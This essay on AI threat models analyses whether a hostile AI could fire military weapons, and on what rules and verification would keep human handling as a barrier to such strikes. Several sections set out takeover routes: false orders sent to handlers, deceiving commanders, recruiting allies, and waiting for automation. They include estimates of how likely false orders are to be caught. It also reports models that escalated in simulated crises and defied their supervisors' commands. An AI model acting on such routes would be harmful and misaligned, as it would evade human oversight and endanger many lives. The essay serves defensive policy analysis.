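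A hostile AI cannot use a weapon that still needs handling unless handlers believe its orders are genuine, some people choose to help it, or machines have replaced the handlers. This limit does not apply to weapons that are already loaded.

### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, the American research organisation RAND examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for such a scenario in nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

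*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, an article in The Sociable, describes a RAND report that considers three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or it could take control without permission. RAND found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It could not rule out extinction from disease, and it concluded that certain greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable if somebody produced enough of them.

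Vermeer explains the nuclear finding by the limits of what the warheads could do, not by the role of handlers. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

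This calculation assumes the AI controls every warhead from the start. By Kristensen and Korda's count, people would have to fit, load or bring back from retirement about 8,800 of them before anyone could launch them all. RAND's finding therefore implies that some people would probably survive even if the handling barrier failed completely, but it is not evidence that the barrier works.

RAND's test is whether an AI could cause human extinction, which is much harder than mass killing. An AI that launched thirty-four warheads, or 1% of those on missiles, would fail that test but could still kill millions of people if the warheads hit large cities.

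The team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. A single strike would not require the last of these. To fire one ship's missiles, an AI would need to control a physical system and, if the weapons weren't ready, persuade people to prepare them.

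#### Objections to the study

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It mainly objects that people who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of nine million surrendered. By that comparison, an AI could take control after killing about 0.01% of the population and then do as it liked. The group also doubts that anyone can predict which methods an AI much cleverer than people would choose, and points out that an AI could pay people to do whatever it couldn't do itself.

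Rotterdam is a more complicated case than the reply suggests, because German troops were already fighting in the Netherlands and then occupied the country for five years. An AI that frightened a government into surrender would still need people, or a great many machines, to enforce its terms. But the reply is right that an attack can have enormous political effects without coming close to causing human extinction.

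A reader defended RAND in the comments, saying that the study had deliberately considered only extinction and that its critics were judging it by a different standard. The reply was that an AI in control of a population would have all the time it wanted to kill the rest. Both points are reasonable. RAND answered the question it set itself, but its conclusion that AI can't cause extinction with nuclear weapons doesn't mean that AI can't do much with them.

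The reply also notes that the full report expresses more concern than Vermeer's article. The report treats the deception of leaders and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, even though its assessment is that some people would survive the consequences.

### Firing what is already loaded

An AI that controlled a launch system could fire the weapons already loaded, but it would need handlers to reload. Even a destroyer with a Tomahawk in every cell could carry out a terrible attack but not sustain a campaign, because it would hold only about a ninth as many Tomahawks as American forces fired at Iran in four weeks this year.

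A launch is also impossible to hide. Once the first missiles leave, people can shut down the system responsible and make other launchers safe. To do much more damage, an AI would have to control many launchers at once, and these usually belong to separate systems with their own crews. The chance that somebody notices presumably rises with each launcher it controls.

These limits offer little reassurance about nuclear missiles on high alert, because handlers have already prepared them for launch and one salvo could be catastrophic. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons. That would reduce this particular risk only if the cuts included weapons that are ready to launch, because dismantling a warhead in central storage doesn't change how many are ready.

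AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to AI. Elected politicians would face a public outcry, as only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such decisions, and China's rules reserve the launch order for the chairman. This is a good reason to think that governments won't deliberately put AI in charge, but not much reason to think that an AI couldn't deceive a leader or gain control that nobody meant to give it.

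The small size of the ready stock also matters less if the first salvo starts a war. Suppose an AI fired one country's missiles at another, and the second government believed that its rival had attacked. Both sides would order their handlers to load everything available. Those orders would be genuine, so even a perfect system for detecting false orders would let them through. The defence against this is political, and depends on the two governments finding out what happened and believing each other before they retaliate.

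### Orders that handlers believe

Deceiving handlers would let an AI use the much larger stock of weapons that aren't ready. Evidence from Minot and obedience experiments suggests that handlers would often carry out a plausible order. The main limit is the number of people involved, since each new order gives someone another chance to ask questions.

The table shows how quickly the overall chance of discovery rises with the number of orders, assuming that the chance is the same for every order and that people judge each order independently.

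| Chance that somebody catches any one false order | Chance that 10 orders all pass | Chance that 50 all pass | Chance that 200 all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost none |

Human handling of munitions is better at preventing a large attack than a small one. If people catch one false order in 100, an AI that needs 10 orders to arm a few aircraft will usually succeed, while one that needs 200 to arm a fleet will usually fail.

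Human handling looks like a stronger barrier than it is if each order is assumed to have an independent chance of being refused, since handlers who accept one order will probably accept a similar one the next day. In peacetime, most of the risk of discovery could come from the first request for live bombs.

An AI might not need to send handlers a false order if it could mislead the commander who issues the real ones. According to The Sociable, the RAND report distinguishes "soft" deception, such as messages that convince leaders a nuclear strike is necessary, from "hard" deception with manipulated technical data. The same distinction applies to conventional strikes. If a false report persuades a commander to order an attack, headquarters will correctly confirm the order to a loader who calls to check.

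#### AI in military planning and logistics

How easily an AI could influence such orders depends partly on how much of the planning already passes through it, and that share is growing fast in the American military. The main platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, ship and flight tracks and intelligence reports on one screen and uses AI to pick out possible targets. More than 100,000 people use it, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October, and Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) describes the new licence.

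Maven began as a way of analysing images and now reaches the systems that matter to handlers. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a profile of the Pentagon's AI chief, reports that it supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. One shared system is easier to work with than ten, but its users lose the chance to notice errors by comparing separate systems.

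The clearest example comes from US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world. When the war with Iran began in February, the command put its data specialists on the operations floor for the first time, and they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One app summarized the day's aircraft movements and cargo flows for the commander in about 15 seconds. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this used to occupy four or five people for hours.

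Those people saved the commander time with the new tool, but they had also been reading the underlying records every day. If a cargo of bombs had gone somewhere unusual, one of them might have noticed. Whether the tool would report it depends on what its builders designed it to detect and whether the tool is trustworthy.

The Pentagon is also making wider use of general-purpose models from the leading AI companies. Its internal generative AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026)). By September, officials were deploying early versions of frontier models tuned for military use and preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026)).

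None of these reports describes a model sending a loading order to a munitions unit. The published uses are summaries, searches and dashboards, and people still decide what to do with them. Today's systems are therefore more likely to give people bad information than to issue false commands, though bad information may be enough to cause a strike.

A model with no hostile plan could also push people towards a strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. The models in both experiments are well behind current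 ones, and a model may behave differently in a game than in a command centre. The results are therefore poor evidence of how the models that armed forces now use would behave, but they are a reason to test those models.

### People who choose to help

Some people might help an AI knowingly, for money or out of conviction. Others might help because they think the AI is serving them. A politician who used an AI to seize power would probably see it as a tool, even if it had aims of its own.

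The need for secrecy limits how many such allies an AI could have. As in the table above, if each ally has a one in 100 chance of giving the plan away, a group of ten has about a 90% chance of keeping the secret and a group of 50 about 60%. Arming a squadron of F-35s for a day takes roughly 22 to 53 people, most of whom would have to be in the same place and hold the right jobs. Arming small drones takes far fewer. Willing allies are therefore a more serious worry with light weapons than with aircraft bombs. They are least worrying with stored nuclear warheads, whose custodians work under much closer supervision.

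A senior officer may be more useful to a hostile AI than the people who handle munitions. One officer who knowingly passed on a false order could set hundreds of loaders to work, and the loaders would not need to know the order was false.

Research on coups helps to explain how a few people can move a large organisation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, studies this question, and Davidson discusses it in the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince each unit that all the others have already joined them. They may seize a radio station and announce that they have won, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement starts to come true. A tenth of the army can be enough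 if the rest wait to see what happens.

A load crew that stays in its barracks stops the aircraft from flying again, whereas soldiers who do the same during a coup let it succeed. In that respect, the need for people's labour is a better protection than the need for their loyalty, because it works even when they are frightened or undecided.

An undecided loader will probably still report for work, because the shift starts at six, the bombs are on the trailer, and everyone else seems to be carrying on. If people carry on by default, Singh's argument weakens the case for the barrier, because each loader takes the others' calm as a sign that the order must be all right.

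### Waiting until machines do the work

A hostile AI could wait for armed forces to replace their handlers with machines. That might take a long time, since robotic bomb loaders are still prototypes and no government has announced a plan to automate the whole route from storage to launcher.

Waiting would also be risky for the AI. Developers replace their models often, so the model that made the plan might be out of use before the robots arrived, and its successor might not share its aims. The longer it waited, the more chances people would have to find out what it intended. If they did, it could defend itself only with weapons that were already loaded.

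Lindsay (2023) gives a more general reason for expecting delay. Commercial AI works well in orderly settings with stable rules and good data, but war is uncertain and opponents try to disrupt each other's plans. For that reason, ambitious plans for military automation have tended to disappoint. The argument is stronger for a flightline under missile attack than for a magazine in a ship's hull, where the pallets are standard and nobody is shooting. It is also three years old, and since then Ukraine's ground robots have taken over many supply runs in extremely disorderly conditions.

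#### What armies lose when they stop needing people

Some researchers worry about the spread of military robots even if no AI is hostile. In the AXRP interview, Davidson argues that leaders who want to seize power illegally now have to rely on many other people, which forces them to find justifications that supporters can accept. American troops, he says, are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a president would struggle to get their help with a coup. Robots could remove that difficulty. Under current law, it might be legal to program them to follow only the head of state's instructions.

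He also cites Ghana, where officers took power in a coup and later handed it back. They were so unpopular that the rest of society stopped cooperating, and they couldn't run the country without their help. The officers wouldn't have needed that help if they'd had an AI that could do the work of the people who refused.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. It argues that governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse an order, and they may not defend a government that mistreats them or the people they come from. Automation weakens both restraints, and competition between states makes automation hard to stop, because a country that insists on human soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't.

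Neither argument is specifically about loaders, and the evidence from munitions crews fits the part of Kulveit and colleagues' account about needing people's cooperation much better than the part about refusal. Handlers have very rarely refused an order because of what the weapons were for, so an army that automated their work would lose little of that restraint. But it would also no longer need to recruit, pay and keep the confidence of thousands of people. A government planning something its own forces would hate can rely on a few loyal pilots more easily than on every munitions squadron in the country, and if it automated the squadrons' work, it would no longer need their cooperation.

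There are reasons to doubt this outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a serious accident with a military robot could interrupt it. Governments also have reason to be cautious, since whoever controls the software of a robot army that obeys only the head of state can turn that army against the head of state.

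### Who repairs the robots?

The usual answer to these worries is that automated armies will still depend on people to make spare parts, repair machines, supply electricity and stand guard. On this view, automation moves the human check from the crews who load weapons to these support workers. RAND's study gives this view some support. It found that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep operating without people to maintain it. The Sociable quotes the study's conclusion that the infrastructure AI depends on today would "almost certainly shut down" if enough people died.

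For a single strike, though, a repair technician is a much weaker check than a loader. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot can load four bombs an hour and runs for 100 hours between repairs. If every technician walked out just after a service, the robot could still load 400 bombs before it broke down, whereas loading stops at once when human loaders walk out. Any robot worth buying will run long enough between repairs to load many bombs. Technicians also know less about the mission than loaders do, since a worn bearing looks the same whatever the robot has been lifting.

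Repair staff matter more in a long conflict. An AI trying to hold territory for years would need parts, fuel and new munitions. Guards and electricians could also cut the power to a robotic magazine in minutes, if they knew why they should and could reach the switch.

This protection lasts only as long as the AI depends on people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a mathematical model of an AI and the people it relies on. As the AI's dependence on them falls to zero, so do its gains from trading with them. In the model, people's leverage protects them only while the AI's dependence and its losses from conflict, added together, exceed the share of resources that people need. Robots that repaired other robots, automated power stations and automated munitions factories would all reduce that dependence. The model is too simple to predict when that might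 happen, but it explains why an AI's reliance on people in the workshop can't permanently replace munitions handlers on the flightline as a barrier to strikes.

In the meantime, people may come to depend on the machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, yet depend on it too much to do so. Independent backups, staff who remember how to do the work, and practice at changing over would all make switching off less disruptive. An air base that had dismissed its load crews ten years earlier could still unplug its robots, but it would then be unable to arm its aircraft. In the middle of a war, a commander who only suspected a problem would probably leave the robots running.

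## Do any rules require people to load or hold weapons, and should they?

An air force that wanted to replace its load crews with robots would face few legal obstacles. Rules on military AI protect the human decision to use force, and safety rules protect people who work near explosives. Hardly any rules are meant to keep people handling weapons as a barrier to a wrong strike.

### What the American directive covers

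The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials normally have to review such a weapon before development begins and again before it enters service.

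According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, no fixed level of judgement counts as "appropriate", because the right amount depends on the weapon and the situation. Judgement also does not have to mean manual control. A commander who decides when and where to release 30 drones could probably satisfy the directive without steering any of them.

The directive probably wouldn't cover a robot that loads bombs, because it exempts unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapon systems. Pentagon lawyers might treat an autoloader inside a howitzer as part of the weapon, but they would still review how people control the firing, not who loads the shells.

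The directive may already be changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision that shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide.

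CSIS also argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive might cover the software that sends orders to munitions units. It still wouldn't require human handlers, but it would require testing of the software that tells them what to load.

#### Proposals in Congress

The House Armed Services Committee has proposed something similar in its defence bill for 2027, which would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst calls this a "big change". A check on planning software could catch errors that load crews can't see.

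The Senate committee's draft focuses on the weapon and its operator. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But a launcher could meet the manual-control requirement even if a machine had loaded it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

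A less prominent provision could help handlers: the Senate committee wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon recorded a near miss whenever a crew questioned a false loading order, it would begin to learn how often crews notice such orders. Congress had not finished the bill by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging it to include strong limits.

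### Nuclear pledges and the United Nations

National pledges on nuclear weapons are about decisions too. Herbert Lin collects the main ones in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Britain promises "human political control" of its weapons at all times. China has joined the United States in stressing human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, and France has endorsed that pledge in similar words.

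In the pledges, the word "executing" comes closest to covering the handling of weapons. A bomber can't carry out a nuclear order until somebody has loaded it, so a lawyer could argue that loading is a critical action. But one person watching a robotic loader on a screen would probably count as a human in the loop. Lin similarly complains about decisions that a fully automated chain could process the warnings and give a president a confident recommendation and still technically satisfy the pledges, although the president would have no other information to judge it by.

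In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, according to Kristensen and Korda. Warhead stores and loading equipment are not normally part of those systems, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

AI is probably entering nuclear forces through maintenance first. Kristensen and Korda report that its main role is generally assumed to be support work, such as predicting which parts will fail, which Lin considers one of the safer uses. That judgment is reasonable for the parts themselves, but the mistake at Minot began when staff swapped one pylon for another whose parts were closer to expiring. A maintenance program could make the same swap for equally good reasons, and nobody would think of it as a nuclear decision.

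### Safety rules favour fewer people

A basic principle of American explosives safety is to expose the fewest people to the smallest amount of explosive for the shortest time. A safety officer applying it would welcome a machine that could load bombs reliably with nobody nearby. The officer would not object to a robot because it replaced a person, though they might reject one that dropped munitions.

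Nuclear rules are stricter about the people around weapons, but they don't require anyone to be present. The American two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, but a store with nobody in it doesn't break that rule. The Pentagon's reliability program, which Lin describes, continuously checks the conduct, health and finances of people with access to nuclear weapons. It makes handlers more trustworthy but doesn't set a minimum number of them.

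The U.S. Air Force's own manuals come closest to banning automated loading. With a few exceptions, they allow only certified crews to load munitions, which, read literally, rules out loading by a robot alone. But the Air Force wrote these rules to make loading safe and competent, and it could change them without asking Congress.

| Rule | What it mainly protects | Would it forbid fully automated loading? |
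|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over the use of force | Almost certainly not |
| Senate committee's draft | Supervision, manual control and the nuclear decision | No |
| National nuclear pledges | Human control of nuclear decisions | Probably not, though "executing" is open to argument |
| General Assembly resolution | Human control of nuclear command | No |
| Explosives safety rules | People near explosives | No, and they favour it if the machine is safe |
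| U.S. Air Force loading manuals | Safe, competent loading | Yes as written, but the Air Force can change them |

### Proposals that would keep a physical step

Proposals to keep warheads and missiles apart are older than the current worry about AI. In 1996 the Canberra Commission, an expert panel set up by the Australian government, recommended taking nuclear forces off alert and removing warheads from their missiles. The following year Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, proposed a "strategic escrow". Under his plan, the United States would move warheads into storage and let Russian observers count them in and out, in the hope that Russia would do the same.

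Also in 1997, Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued in *Scientific American* for taking missiles off what they called hair-trigger alert. Blair had been a missile launch officer. They discussed removing warheads, and also a simpler step used in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. At each silo, crews set a safety switch that a launch officer could not reset remotely. The warhead stayed on its missile, but someone had to visit the silo before the missile could be launched.

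These authors wanted to prevent accidental and unauthorised launches. Their proposals would work equally well against hostile software.

There seems to be no comparable body of proposals for conventional weapons, so the following versions are extensions of the nuclear ones:

- An army could store drones in containers without their warheads or fuzes, which a crew would fit before putting the container on alert.
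- It could park self-loading howitzers with shells but no propellant charges. The guns couldn't fire until somebody brought the charges.
- It could put a person beside each launcher with a switch that physically breaks the firing circuit and that no remote command can close.

The drone rule seems to offer the most protection for the effort it requires. A small team could arm 100 drones in a few hours, so an army could wait until a crisis began to arm them. During the years of peace before that, an intruder in the control software could launch only unarmed drones.

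The switch is better for weapons that must be ready within minutes, but it protects less. A false message may lead the person beside the launcher to close the switch, and then no manual work remains to delay the attack.

### The case against

The most serious objection to storing warheads apart from their missiles is that it can tempt an enemy to strike first. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in silos and keeps their warheads in four stores, and each attacking warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target. If the country's warheads were on the missiles, an attacker would need 100 warheads to hit every silo once, and about ten missiles would survive. With the warheads in storage, the attacker could aim two of its own warheads at each store, eight in all, and leave the country with an average of one.

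A country that knows this will want to fit its warheads early in a crisis, and its rival will want to attack before it finishes. The Obama administration considered lower alert levels in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review and rejected them partly for this reason. More stores would reduce the danger, but each store needs guards and custodians. Submarines at sea could deter such an attack, but only because their missiles already have warheads fitted, so the country would protect its silos from hostile software while accepting the same risk at sea.

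Separate storage also slows retaliation, which can help when the warning is false. Lin recalls that a training tape loaded into an American warning computer caused a false alarm in November 1979. He argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as an attack. Officers discovered the error within minutes, long before anyone could have fitted a warhead. After a real attack, though, a government could lose its weapons because of the same delay, and an enemy who expects that may be harder to deter.

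For air defence, any delay is unacceptable. Directive 3000.09 already waives the senior review for human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. A handling rule would need the same exemption, which would be awkward on a destroyer because the same block of cells can hold both interceptors and Tomahawks. The navy would have to design a physical step for the Tomahawk canisters that didn't apply to the interceptors beside them.

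Manual steps can also kill people. In 1967 a stray electrical surge fired a rocket from a parked aircraft on the carrier USS Forrestal, and the fire that followed killed 134 sailors. Handlers had removed a safety pin and connected the rocket early to save time. The disaster is evidence both for and against requiring manual steps, because the safeguard they bypassed would have prevented the launch, but the work also put dozens of people beside loaded aircraft. A rule that sent crews out to fit fuzes near the front in Ukraine, within reach of Russian drones, would be very hard to defend.

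The shortage of people is also a problem. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, mainly because fewer young men were reaching military age. This helps to explain why a South Korean company wants a howitzer with a crew of three. Keeping one person at a launcher day and night takes about five people, once leave and training are included, so an army with 100 drone containers would need about 500 people to keep one at each. Storing the warheads separately would take far fewer people, because one team could serve many containers.

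A rival might also ignore the rule. If it could launch at once while an army that followed the rule needed half a day to arm its drones, that army might lose many of them on the ground. This matters most to an army that fears a surprise attack, since days of rising tension would give it time to arm the drones.

These drawbacks vary so much between weapons that a single rule would be a mistake. Separate storage makes the most sense for bombers' nuclear weapons, which the United States already keeps off the aircraft, and for drones that may wait months for a target. It makes little sense for air defence or for artillery in action.

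### Could anyone verify such a rule?

Lin concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can detect missile tests and the construction of silos and submarines, but not the software inside a computer. Inspectors would do little better, because they would have to examine the code that was actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose.

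A promise about warheads is easier to check, because a warhead is a physical object and plutonium gives off radiation. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could choose a missile, count its warheads, and use neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists detected a nuclear warhead inside a closed launch tube on the Soviet cruiser Slava. Radiation detection could also help inspectors check sealed canisters, though heavy shielding can hide some warheads, especially those that use uranium instead of plutonium.

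Spot checks are much better at finding large violations than small ones. Suppose a country declares that none of its 400 missiles carries a warhead, and inspectors check 18 at random, the maximum number of inspections a year under New START. If the country has secretly armed 40, the inspectors have about an 86% chance of finding at least one. If it has armed four, the chance is about 17%. Four armed missiles would hardly change the military balance, but hostile software could use them to destroy four cities.

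Counting the warheads in storage would be harder than checking missiles. No treaty has required it, and governments guard their warhead designs closely. Inspectors would also need to confirm that there were no undeclared stores. Checking that launchers are empty avoids some of these problems, because a warhead in a secret store is not on a missile.

Easy inspection matters less if a state can break its promise as soon as the inspectors leave. The times below are rough estimates.

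| Promise | What inspectors could examine | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| No warheads on silo-based missiles | Randomly chosen missiles, with radiation detectors | Days for a few missiles, many months for hundreds |
| No warheads in drone containers | Opened containers | About four hours per 100 drones for a team of four |
| A manual switch at each launcher | The switch and its wiring | Hours or days |
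| No AI in the launch system | Whatever code the owner chooses to show | Minutes or less |

Promises about the physical state of weapons are therefore easier to verify than promises about software, but much easier only for nuclear weapons. An inspector who found 100 drones unarmed one day would know little about whether they were armed the next. Even nuclear verification is at a low point. Kristensen and Korda note that the end of New START removed the official figures on American and Russian deployments, and on-site inspections had already stopped in 2020.

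Verification matters less if the aim is to protect a country from its own software. Lin distinguishes the danger from an adversary's AI, which only an agreement could limit, from the danger from a government's own AI, which the government can reduce through its own restraint. Storing munitions apart from drones mostly addresses the second danger. If a government keeps its drones unarmed in peacetime, a hostile program in its network can't attack with them, even if rivals keep theirs armed. The rivals' behaviour does affect how much this precaution would disadvantage the government in a war, but it could limit that disadvantage by deciding in advance who may order the drones armed and on what evidence.
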